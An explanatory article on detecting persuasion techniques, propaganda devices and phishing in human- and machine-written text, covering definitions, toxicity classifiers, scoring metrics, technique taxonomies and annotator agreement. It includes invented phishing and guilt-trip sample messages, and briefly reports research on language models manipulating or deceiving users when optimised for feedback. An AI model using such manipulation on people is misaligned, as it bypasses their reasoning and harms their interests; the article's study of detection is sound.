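# Detecting Persuasion Techniques, Propaganda Devices and Scam Patterns in Machine-Generated Text

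## What does it mean to detect manipulation in text?

Manipulation detection is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. It uses detectors, which are systems that automatically label passages of text with terms such as "appeal to fear", "phishing" or "manipulative". Media researchers use detectors to study propaganda, mail providers use them to stop fraud, and AI developers use them to check what their models write. Researchers trained most detectors on text written by people and now also run them on text from language models. To judge whether the labels keep their meaning on machine-generated text, we first need to know what they mean, and their definitions are less settled than the software makes them appear.

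### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, propaganda, phishing

Persuasion is the broadest of these terms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines it as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. For example, a heating engineer might write to a customer, "This boiler burns about a third less gas, so it should pay for itself in six years. My figures are below." This is rational persuasion because it gives the customer reasons they can check.

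Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. A heating engineer selling a boiler might write, "After all I've done for you, you'd let your children sit in a cold house? Sign tonight." The message contains no false statement and gives no reason to buy the boiler. If it works, it works through guilt and hurry. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sets out three main families of accounts, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, nagging involves no trick, so the trickery account leaves it out, and the pressure account leaves out well-placed exaggeration. The difference between tricks and pressure matters to anyone building a detector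 because they leave different traces in the wording.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. True statements can deceive too, as when a seller says "No customer has ever complained about this model" of a model that went on sale yesterday. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

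*A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) uses a 1938 definition from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which describes propaganda as opinion or action "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" of other people toward predetermined ends. A state gas company that fills social media with "Real patriots heat with our gas" before an energy vote would be making propaganda. The claims in propaganda can be true or false, and its aims can be harmful or harmless. The gas company's slogan also uses a persuasion technique, which is a named rhetorical move that a reader can label in a text. This one is called "flag-waving". Researchers use the term "propaganda technique" if they created their list of labels for propaganda.

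Phishing is the narrowest term. A phishing message poses as legitimate to get the reader to give up credentials, money or access: "We have suspended your gas account. Please confirm your card details within 24 hours to avoid disconnection." The glossary entry *phishing* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists eight official definitions, all of which combine some pretence with an attempt to obtain information. Phishing is unusual because it depends on a plain fact about the sender, such as whether the message really came from the gas company.

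### Technique, intent and effect

A detector given that last message could look for a technique in the text, an intent in the author, or an effect on the reader.

The technique is visible in the message's wording, which threatens disconnection and sets a deadline. When such a feature appears in a conversation, researchers often call it a manipulative cue. The intent is harder to identify, since the same words could come from a thief, the gas company, or a security team running a staff drill. Da San Martino and colleagues argue that a detector can find rhetorical techniques directly in a text, but that identifying the intent behind a propaganda campaign takes analysis beyond individual texts, for instance of which accounts spread the material and whether they act together.

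The effect of a manipulative message depends on who is reading. NIST researchers working on a scale for phishing emails found that whether someone clicks depends on both the observable cues in the message, of which they list 23, and the user's context, such as their job. A fake invoice that looks absurd to a physicist may look routine to a bookkeeper. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in total, Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often a language model made manipulative moves in conversation (propensity) and how far people's beliefs or actions changed (efficacy). Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. The efficacy measure also includes changes of mind brought about by fair argument, so it does not isolate successful manipulation, but the result is still a reason not to treat a count of cues as a measure of harm.

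Ordinary and official language often does not separate the three targets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "deceive" is a success verb, so a message that nobody believes has deceived nobody, whatever its author wanted. The EU's AI Act also tests for effect, prohibiting certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tests for intent, instructing an automated judge to treat manipulation as behavior "intended to control, influence, or deceive the user". The judge sees only the transcript. A high rating is decent evidence that the transcript contains manipulative moves, but inferring intent takes a further argument, and philosophers dispute whether text alone can supply it.

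### Base models and their continuations

Intent is even stranger when the author is a language model. Developers first train the model only to predict text, using a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. The result is called a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model, the kind people use in chatbots.

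A base model only continues the text it is given. Given "Dear customer, we have noticed unusual activity on your account", it will quite likely continue with a request for a click or a password, because emails that open that way often do. Given the first lines of a leaflet on fraud prevention, the same model would continue the leaflet. A post-trained model that received the email opening in a chat might reply with a question about what the user wanted done with it.

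A standard way to measure an unwanted property of a model's continuations is to give the model a prompt, generate a continuation, and score it with a classifier. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes this method for toxicity, a catch-all term for rude and abusive language. In the best-known example, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and used the first halves as prompts for five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each prompt. Even when the prompt was not toxic, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations would be toxic ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, depending on the model.

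Those figures depend on the classifier's accuracy, which Gehman and colleagues checked by hand on two small samples. Their judgments agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 passages generated by GPT-2. The correlation between their judgments and its scores was also lower for the GPT-2 passages, at 0.65 compared with 0.83 for the web documents. The samples may also have differed in length and subject, so these results don't establish that machine writing caused the drop. They are still an early reason for caution about applying a detector for human text to generated text.

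### Why toxicity scores leave a gap

The classifier was Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but researchers may well keep treating toxicity as the general measure of harmful text.

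Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion, whereas a manipulator usually wants the other person to stay. The message about the suspended gas account is courteous, and its wording doesn't reveal that the sender is not the gas company. The engineer's guilt trip contains no insult either. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective scores a short text without the sender, the target or the earlier conversation, which limits it to surface features. Some toxicity detectors do use conversational context, but *MentalManip* (2024), which introduced a dataset of manipulative dialogue, notes that even these focus on explicit toxicity and overlook implicit verbal manipulation. Some text is both toxic and manipulative, as intimidation often is.

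For *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 short English examples in ten categories, scored them for toxicity, and compared their scores with Perspective's. Blackmail lines averaged 68.2% on the human scale and 15.7% on Perspective's. One of them, an offer to keep a secret "as long as you do what I tell you", got 11.6% from Perspective. Gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgment, averaged 56.5% on the human scale and 15.5% on Perspective's. Perspective also scored some harmless remarks too high. On a set of these, most of them containing swear words, its average was 80.9%, compared with a human average of 5.4%.

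These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat. The benchmark was designed to make Perspective fail, and the researchers kept 15 examples in each category only after checking that Perspective missed them. They also assumed, when scoring the examples, that the writer meant harm. One gaslighting example reads, in full, "You shouldn't think that way." Without that assumption, it is hard to call Perspective's score of 11.3% a mistake. The study is good evidence that toxicity scores track swearing more closely than pressure, but weak evidence of how often manipulation goes undetected in ordinary use.

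Jigsaw's definition also labels a comment by its effect, "likely to make people leave", although the classifier sees only text. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, the opposite of what the definition would predict. The same comment can repel some readers and engage others. A definition of manipulation by its effect on "the reader" would have the same problem.

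Some researchers measure toxicity and persuasion techniques separately. *The "Right" Discourse on Migration* (2025) applied one classifier for toxicity and another for 20 persuasion techniques to political tweets.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors count how often each word or short phrase occurs in a message. They learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each count, so "verify" and "suspended" might make a phishing label more likely.

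The technique classifier for the migration tweets was a fine-tuned transformer. This is a neural network that first learns from large amounts of text to represent each word based on the words around it. Researchers then train it further on labelled examples.

An LLM judge is a language model that gets written definitions in its prompt and returns a label or a score, without special training. The prompts in *Jagged Judges* (2026) are typical. They assign the role of judge, then give the policy that defines the category, then the text, and then ask for a yes-or-no label or a rating from 1 to 5. Rewriting the policy changes what the judge looks for. In an early version, Piedras and colleagues gave GPT-3 two worked examples and asked whether each of their test lines was toxic. It flagged 69% of the blackmail, but also 79.2% of the harmless set. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, but the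 result shows that a judge can rely too heavily on swear words, as older classifiers did.

### How to score a detector

Suppose two researchers collect 100 messages and settle that 20 are manipulative and 80 harmless. They run a detector and get this (invented) result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

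The detector is right on 85 messages, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 80.

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of manipulative messages that the detector finds: 15 of 20, or 0.75. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, a test of moderation systems on real chatbot failures, call these the two fundamental metrics, one for keeping false alarms down and the other for catching unsafe content. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

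$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

For comparison, the technique classifier in *The "Right" Discourse on Migration* reached 0.62 on its English test set, with a version of F1 adapted to hierarchical labels.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector wrongly flags, here 10 of 80, or 0.125. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, gives examples of such errors: a bank's fraud warning, a victim describing a past scam, and friends joking about a bet. It stresses that these errors matter at scale because harmful messages are rare.

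F1 never uses the 70 harmless messages that the detector rightly left alone. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells. Writing TP for manipulative messages flagged, FN for manipulative messages missed, FP for harmless messages flagged and TN for harmless messages left alone:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$$= \frac{15 \times 70 - 10 \times 5}{\sqrt{25 \times 20 \times 80 \times 75}} = \frac{1000}{1732} \approx 0.58$$

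The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). In a set of 20 manipulative and 80 harmless messages, a detector that flipped a coin for each message would flag about 10 of the manipulative ones and 40 of the harmless ones. Its F1 would be 0.29, which could be mistaken for some skill, but its MCC would be 0.

All of these numbers depend on a threshold. Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be for the text to be flagged. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Gehman and colleagues set theirs at 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues found that other studies used cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting them.

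The table also takes for granted that the researchers knew which 20 messages were manipulative. In practice that comes from human labellers, who disagree. Let the rows now stand for one reader's labels and the columns for a second reader's. The two agree on 85 messages, but some of that agreement is luck. The first reader calls 20% of messages manipulative and the second 25%, so if each labelled at random at those rates they would still agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65 of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers actually achieve:

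$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among any number of labellers, even when some have skipped items. Gamma measures agreement when readers mark passages inside a text, where they can disagree about where a technique begins and ends as well as what to call it. If two careful readers have an agreement score of only 0.57, some of a detector's "errors" against one reader's labels would count as correct against the other's.

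## Which techniques are on the lists, and do readers agree on them?

A technique detector can only return labels that appear on a list. The lists in use today go back to a 1937 newsletter article. Researchers have revised them several times since, either because they had noticed a new technique or because they had too few examples of an old one.

### From seven devices to 25 techniques

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) taught American readers to recognize seven devices. Name calling attaches a bad name, such as "communist", to a person or idea, and glittering generalities attach good ones, such as "freedom". Transfer borrows the prestige of a flag or a church, while a testimonial borrows that of a person or organization. Plain folks presents a politician as an ordinary person, for example by showing him eating apple pie. Band wagon is the claim that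 everybody else already supports the cause. Card-stacking covers omission, distortion and lying.

Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, attributes the unsigned article to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College. Within a few years, an estimated one million schoolchildren were using Miller's devices. Social scientists found them less useful because the categories overlap, which makes them hard to count. Other critics complained that the devices encouraged people to distrust all propaganda without helping them tell good from bad. Both criticisms also apply to the later lists.

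The modern series starts with *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, 451 news articles in which professional annotators marked every passage that used one of 18 techniques. From the many candidates (Wikipedia listed 69 at the time), they kept those that occur in journalism and that a reader can judge from the article alone.

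That condition ruled out card-stacking, since a reader who doesn't know a fact can't notice that an article omits it. The Institute had already called card-stacking the hardest device to detect, partly for this reason. The 18 techniques therefore cover how an article argues but little of what it conceals. A sober article that omitted all the evidence against its conclusion could receive no labels.

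Seven techniques make up 86% of the 7,485 labels in the corpus. The examples below are invented and set in a town where the council wants to close the swimming pool.

| Technique | What it is | Example | Labels in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional force | "this heartless raid on our pool" | 2,547 |
| Name calling or labelling | A label that the audience hates or loves | "the penny-pinchers in the town hall" | 1,294 |
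| Repetition | The same message again and again | "They lied in May. They lied in June. They are lying now." | 767 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger or smaller than it is | "the worst decision in the town's history" | 571 |
| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | "Can this mayor even read a balance sheet?" | 562 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Building support through anxiety about the alternative | "Close it, and children will drown in the canal." | 367 |
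| Flag-waving | Playing on pride in a nation or other group | "Real Millbrook people stand by their pool." | 330 |

The count for repetition is rather high because annotators marked the original phrase as well as the repeats. Loaded language and name calling together account for just over half of all labels. The annotators found only 15 straw men, in which a writer refutes a distorted version of what an opponent said, so a detector trained on this corpus has about 170 examples of loaded language for every straw man.

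The list soon became shorter. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition, part of the long-running SemEval series, in which teams built detectors for an extended version of the corpus. The organizers merged straw man and red herring (changing the subject) into whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy). They also merged bandwagon with *reductio ad Hitlerum* (discrediting an idea by pointing out that hated people like it) and dropped deliberate vagueness, which left 14 techniques. They made these changes because they expected the competing systems to have too few examples of the rare techniques to learn from, not because the annotators had changed their minds about the categories.

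The next major revision, for *SemEval-2023*, expanded the list to 23 techniques and sorted them into six groups. *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting corpus, which has 1,612 articles in six languages and more than 37,000 marked passages. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that added two more techniques and covered parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages. A separate but related list for internet memes has 22 techniques, two of which occur only in images.

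| Group | On the 2019 list | Added in 2023 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name calling, doubt, guilt by association (formerly *reductio ad Hitlerum*) | Appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation | |
| Justification | Flag-waving, appeal to authority, appeal to fear or prejudice, appeal to popularity (formerly bandwagon) | Appeal to values | |
| Distraction | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism | | Appeal to pity |
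| Simplification | Causal oversimplification, false dilemma (formerly black-and-white fallacy) | Consequential oversimplification | False equivalence |
| Call | Slogans, conversation killer (formerly thought-terminating cliché) | Appeal to time | |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition, obfuscation | | |

Most of the older names are self-explanatory. Causal oversimplification means assuming one cause when there are several, and a false dilemma means presenting only two options when there are more. A conversation killer is a phrase that discourages further thought, such as "it is what it is". Obfuscation is deliberately unclear language that leaves the audience to supply its own meaning.

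The 2023 additions are techniques that the researchers kept finding in the news. Appeal to hypocrisy was previously part of whataboutism. It attacks the critic, as in "You want to save energy, but you drive an SUV", while whataboutism now covers only changing the topic. Questioning the reputation targets someone's moral character, and doubt now covers only their competence and credibility. Appeal to values links an idea to a value such as fairness or tradition, which is much of what Miller meant by glittering generalities. Consequential oversimplification is the slippery slope argument, which claims that one small step will start a chain of increasingly improbable consequences. Appeal to time argues that it is time to act. Of the 2025 additions, false equivalence treats very different things as equal because they share one feature, and appeal to pity uses sympathy or guilt in place of evidence.

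Text can receive these labels without being manipulative. The *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, which defines all 25 techniques, illustrates the appeal to time with "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy", from Martin Luther King's 1963 speech at the Lincoln Memorial. The organizers of the 2020 competition used the same speech to illustrate repetition. Citing a real expert on the subject still counts as an appeal to authority if the text relies on the expert's standing to justify a claim. The techniques are also common in political speech. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one in 50% of sentences from Bulgarian parliamentary debates, 46% from Polish ones and 59% from Russian posts on Telegram. When about half of all sentences get a label, the presence of a label isn't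 enough to identify a speaker as manipulative.

### Lists made for other purposes

The news lists are meant for text in which a writer addresses the public about a third party. Other researchers started from situations where one person tries to get something out of another, and ended up with different categories.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini's *Influence* (1984) uses six principles to explain why people comply with requests. People return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already said or done (consistency), follow others (social proof), obey experts and superiors (authority), say yes to those they like (liking), and want what is running out (scarcity). Cialdini later added a seventh, unity, the pull of a shared identity. Researchers who study phishing often borrow these principles as labels, but the principles are hypotheses about the reader's mind. Labelling an email "scarcity"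 means predicting why it might work, which is a bigger claim than noting that it contains a deadline.

The 23 cues on the NIST scale for phishing emails require less interpretation. They include spelling errors, a generic greeting, threatening language, a request for sensitive information, and a sender who poses as a colleague or an authority. Several cues, such as a misleading link or an out-of-date logo, are good evidence of phishing, but a reader who has only the words of the message can't check them.

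For conversation, *MentalManip* labels 4,000 film dialogues with 11 techniques adapted from the psychologist George Simon's work on manipulative people, among them intimidation, accusation, shaming or belittling, and playing the victim. It also records which of five vulnerabilities in the other person the speaker exploits, such as low self-esteem or an exaggerated sense of responsibility. No news list has anything comparable, since a newspaper doesn't know its readers' individual vulnerabilities. About 70% of the dialogues count as manipulative by majority vote, but only 54% carry a technique that at least two of the three annotators picked, so in many dialogues the annotators agreed that there was manipulation but not on which technique was used.

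In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) focus on chatbots. They describe manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and they map psychological mechanisms of persuasion to features of a model's behavior. Some of these features, such as threats or pressure to conform, are plainly manipulative. Others, such as building rapport or adapting to the user, are harmless in most conversations and become worrying only in combination with something else. They call their set of mechanisms a starting point and acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and also shames the client about their body.

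### One message, three lists

Suppose an employee gets this (invented) 60-word message:

> Hi, it's Dana from payroll. Everyone else on your team confirmed their bank details yesterday, so you're the only one holding us up. I stayed until nine last night covering for you, and I expected better. Either you send me your login before noon or nobody gets paid on Friday. Please don't mention this to Mark. He has enough worries.

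Someone who labelled it with the 25 news techniques, then the NIST cues, then the techniques of *MentalManip*, might reasonably arrive at the following.

| Words in the message | News list | Phishing list | Conversational list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it's Dana from payroll" | – | Poses as a colleague | – |
| "Everyone else on your team confirmed" | Appeal to popularity | – | – |
| "you're the only one holding us up" | – | – | Accusation |
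| "I stayed until nine last night covering for you" | Appeal to pity | – | Playing the victim |
| "I expected better" | – | – | Shaming |
| "send me your login" | – | Request for sensitive information | – |
| "before noon" | – | Urgency | – |
| "Either you … or nobody gets paid" | False dilemma, appeal to fear | Threatening language | Intimidation |
| "Please don't mention this to Mark" | – | – | – |

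Only the threat about Friday's pay has a label in every column. The news labels identify several bad arguments but not the attempt to get a password. The 2019 list would cover even fewer of those arguments, because it did not yet include appeal to pity. The phishing cues cover the request for the login but not the guilt meant to make the employee comply. The conversational labels describe the guilt well, but they would be the same if Dana were asking for a harmless favor.

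If Dana does work in payroll, the message is not phishing, but the conversational labels all still apply because Dana is pressuring the employee in the same way. A security officer would probably find the request for secrecy the most alarming line, but it has no obvious place on any of the three lists.

Several cells in the table are debatable. "Before noon" could be labelled an appeal to time, though the official definition is about an idea whose time has come, and a payroll deadline fits that only loosely. "I expected better" might count as questioning the reputation. A reader has to make several such choices to label a single message, and a corpus contains thousands of messages.

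### How far trained annotators agree

Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators because early trials had shown that untrained ones tend to miss propaganda in texts they agree with. In a pilot, four of the professionals independently labelled six articles. Gamma, which measures agreement on passages marked within a text, was 0.34 for the passages alone and 0.31 for passages and labels together.

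The researchers formed two teams to annotate the full corpus. In each team, two people annotated the same articles separately, then met with a third, the consolidator, to settle on a final version.

| | Passages only (gamma) | Passages and labels (gamma) |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, before discussion | 0.30 and 0.34 | 0.24 and 0.28 |
| Each annotator against the final version | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.74 |

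The upper row is the best estimate of how well two independent readers agree, although gamma is a strict measure that tends to give low values. The lower row compares annotators with a final version that they had helped to write, so it shows how much of each person's work was kept after the meeting and should not be read as an improvement in agreement. Da San Martino and colleagues give the average from this comparison, 0.6, when they describe the quality of the annotation in 2020. A second team would have to consolidate the same articles from scratch to show how reproducible the final version is, but in 2019 the two teams worked on different articles.

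The scores fall only slightly when labels also have to match, so the annotators mostly agreed on a passage's label once both had marked it, but they often didn't notice the same passages. In the first stage, 11,122 instances were marked by only one annotator, and the consolidated version kept 5,921 of them. If that count is comparable with the corpus total of 7,485, one of two trained professionals had missed roughly four in five of the instances in the final corpus, and presumably both missed others.

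Better training might improve agreement, but agreement was still low among the trained annotators in the six-language campaign behind the 2023 corpus. About 40 annotators, most of them media analysts or linguists, prepared with 60 pages of guidelines, an online test and trial articles. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.342 before curation, compared with a commonly recommended minimum of 0.667. The better half of the annotators reached 0.415 and the weaker half 0.250. Two experienced annotators who labelled the same Italian articles and later became curators reached 0.588.

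These averages hide large differences between techniques. Where two annotators had marked nearly the same passage, they disagreed about loaded language in 4% of cases and about appeal to hypocrisy in 3%. The figure was 50% for whataboutism and red herring. It was 44% for repetition, where a definition that combined two different things contributed to the disagreement. Annotators can also disagree on borderline cases of easy techniques. Italian and German annotators labelled words for "fascist" or "fascism" as loaded language, while a Polish annotator labelled them as name calling and a Russian one as repetition.

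Stefanovitch and Piskorski blame most of the disagreement on annotators who didn't follow the guidelines. Some media analysts used their own knowledge of a topic, which the guidelines forbade, or treated the task as fact-checking. Others took "simplification" to mean any simple account, when the term referred only to particular patterns of faulty reasoning. This explanation fits the results for false dilemma, where the disagreement rate was 40% overall but only 15% among the better annotators, so people can evidently learn to identify it. It fits red herring less well, since the better annotators disagreed in 60% of cases, more than the group as a whole, though there may have been few such cases. I expect training to fix only part of the problem, because identifying a red herring requires deciding what the discussion was supposed to be about, and careful readers can differ on that.

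Annotators of the newer Slavic corpus had difficulty with much the same techniques. According to Piskorski and colleagues, the hardest were those that require a reader to follow an argument over a long stretch of text, such as whataboutism, straw man and false equivalence, or to notice that clarity is missing, as with obfuscation. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) reports a higher figure, 0.63, for a corpus of Indian news with 20 techniques. This is an F1 score for overlapping passages, which does not correct for chance agreement, and it is based on only 46 passages in 20 articles. But the researchers deliberately included borderline cases, so agreement might have been higher on ordinary articles.

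### When a language model goes first

Agreement was even lower in an experiment with short texts. For *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) took 355 tweets that earlier annotators had classed as propaganda from HQP, a dataset on Russian propaganda. Three people assigned each tweet to one of three broad categories and then chose the most important of the 14 techniques from 2020. Alpha was 0.12 for the techniques, and all three people chose the same one for only 8% of tweets. Agreement was low partly because most of the tweets contained several techniques and the annotators had to decide which mattered most.

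Agreement on the broad categories was little better, with an alpha of 0.21. At least two of the three annotators chose the same category for 88% of tweets, but choosing at random among three categories would produce such a majority 78% of the time.

The researchers then had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, mark the propagandistic passages in each tweet and suggest a technique for each passage. In a second round, three annotators saw these suggestions before choosing a label for the whole tweet. They did not see the model's own label for the whole tweet.

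| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, three broad categories | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Alpha, 14 techniques | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| All three chose the same technique | 8% | 48% |
| Average time per tweet | 152 seconds | 41 seconds |

This may be because the suggestions directed everyone's attention to the passages that mattered, which would be a real gain, given how often the professionals in 2019 overlooked things. Or the annotators may have relied on the model and agreed with each other because they had all read the same suggestions. Sahitaj and colleagues call this risk automation bias, and hid the model's overall label to reduce it.

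Annotators could probably often guess the overall label even though it was hidden. In tweets with at least three marked passages, the suggestion for the first passage was identical to the hidden label 77% of the time, so an annotator in a hurry could usually reproduce the model's answer by copying that suggestion. The annotators' majority choices matched the hidden labels very closely, with a kappa of 0.84, but this could be because they copied the suggestions or because the model was right.

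The two rounds differed in other ways too. The second used different tweets, balanced across the labels the model had assigned. A newcomer replaced the most experienced annotator, and the other two had practised on the first round. A better test would give some annotators deliberately wrong suggestions and count how often they followed them. Without such a test, the rise from 0.12 to 0.59 is good evidence that suggestions make labels more consistent and faster to produce, but weak evidence that they make labels more accurate.

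### What disagreement does to a detector's score

When a detector finds an instance that the annotators missed, it is scored as a false positive. Suppose a set of articles contains 40 instances of loaded language and the annotators marked 20 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 40, so its recall would be 1. But its precision would be 0.5, because half of its flags would match no label, and its F1 would be 0.67. A worse detector that had learned the annotators' habits, including what they tend to overlook, could score higher.

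A detector's F1 is therefore hard to interpret without a human score on the same measure. If a second trained reader would score 0.6 against the same labels, a detector at 0.55 does nearly as well as a person. A detector at 0.8 may have learned the conventions of a particular annotation team, which makes it useful for reproducing that team's work but less useful for other purposes. Consolidated labels should be more complete than one reader's, so the human score has to come from someone who took no part in the consolidation.

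How much disagreement between annotators matters also depends on how researchers use the labels. A label on a single passage is unreliable, especially for a technique like red herring, where trained people disagreed half the time. Comparisons between large collections are more reliable. If annotators miss half the loaded language in each of two collections, both counts are too low, but the ratio between them is still right. The ratio will be wrong if one collection is written in a style that makes the technique harder to spot.

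## How do propaganda detectors work?

Anyone who builds a propaganda detector must first decide whether to label whole articles, paragraphs, or passages of a few words. This choice determines how the detector works. It also affects the F1 score so much that a detector scoring 0.9 on paragraphs may be no better than one scoring 0.5 on passages.

### Classifying whole articles

The simplest task is to decide whether an article is propaganda. Early detectors used word counts, while most newer ones are fine-tuned transformers. The transformer represents each token of the article as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and combines these vectors into one for the whole text, for example by averaging them. Developers add a small layer called a classification head, which calculates a single number *z* from the combined vector. The sigmoid function turns *z* into a probability between 0 and 1:

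$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the training data label an article as propaganda, but the detector gives it a probability of only 0.3. The training program then slightly changes the weights in the head and the transformer so that the article would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this for every article in the training data, usually several times.

Many transformers can process only about 512 tokens at once, but the articles in the 2020 competition corpus averaged 875 words. Some developers cut off everything past the limit. *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that kept the first 510 tokens of each article. That team was labelling the article's genre, which is often clear from the opening, but a propaganda detector that did the same would miss a scare story in the last paragraph. Other developers split the text into overlapping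 windows and combine the results.

A label for a whole article is also hard to check, because an analyst can't see which sentences led to it. This is one reason researchers moved to shorter units of text.

### Finding passages and naming the techniques

For the 2020 competition, Da San Martino and colleagues split propaganda detection into two separately scored tasks. In the first, teams had to find every passage that used a propaganda technique. In the second, they received the correct passages and had to name the technique in each.

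A detector finds passages by tagging each token B (the beginning of a passage), I (inside one), or O (outside any).

| Councillors | approved | this | heartless | raid | on | our | pool | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | B | I | I | I | I | I | O |

The classification head now works on each token's vector separately. Many teams added a conditional random field, which scores all the tags together and so avoids impossible sequences, such as an I straight after an O. The winning team, Hitachi, combined several transformers and trained them to name the technique for each token and, at the same time, to decide whether the sentence contained propaganda. Its F1 was 0.52, with partial credit for passages that overlapped with the annotators'.

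To name the technique used in a passage, a detector takes the passage and usually some of the surrounding text, scores each of the 14 techniques, and returns the one with the highest score. The best team, ApplicaAI, reached an F1 of 0.64. It had enlarged its training data by labelling more text with a preliminary detector and treating those labels as human ones. A baseline that used only passage length scored 0.25, mainly by recognizing loaded language, which is usually short.

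The score of 0.64 overstates what a complete detector could do, because nobody marks the passages in advance in real use. Two competitions in 2019 required systems to both find and classify the passages, and the best F1 scores were 0.25 and 0.10, which led Da San Martino and colleagues to separate the tasks.

### Labelling paragraphs

A paragraph can contain several techniques, so a paragraph detector must be able to return several labels. Developers give the classification head one output per technique and apply the sigmoid function to each output separately, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Here is an invented example: "The penny-pinchers in the town hall have approved this heartless raid on our pool. Close it, and children will drown in the canal." A detector might return the following probabilities, which are also invented.

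| Technique | Probability | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Flagged at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Name calling | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal to fear | 0.38 | No | Yes |
| Doubt | 0.12 | No | No |

Detectors often assign low probabilities to techniques that were rare in the training data, so developers tend to set the threshold for reporting a technique below 0.5. For the 2025 Slavic competition, Piskorski and colleagues built a baseline with a threshold of 0.3 for all 25 techniques. In *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, Hromádka, Smoleň and colleagues (2023) set one threshold for languages in the training data and another for languages that were not.

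In *Hidden Persuasion*, Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025) chose a separate threshold for each technique. They repeatedly set aside part of their training data, found the threshold with the best F1 on that part, and used the median of these thresholds. This helps with rare techniques, but the best threshold depends on how common a technique is. A detector tuned on Telegram posts could therefore flag far too much or far too little in other kinds of text.

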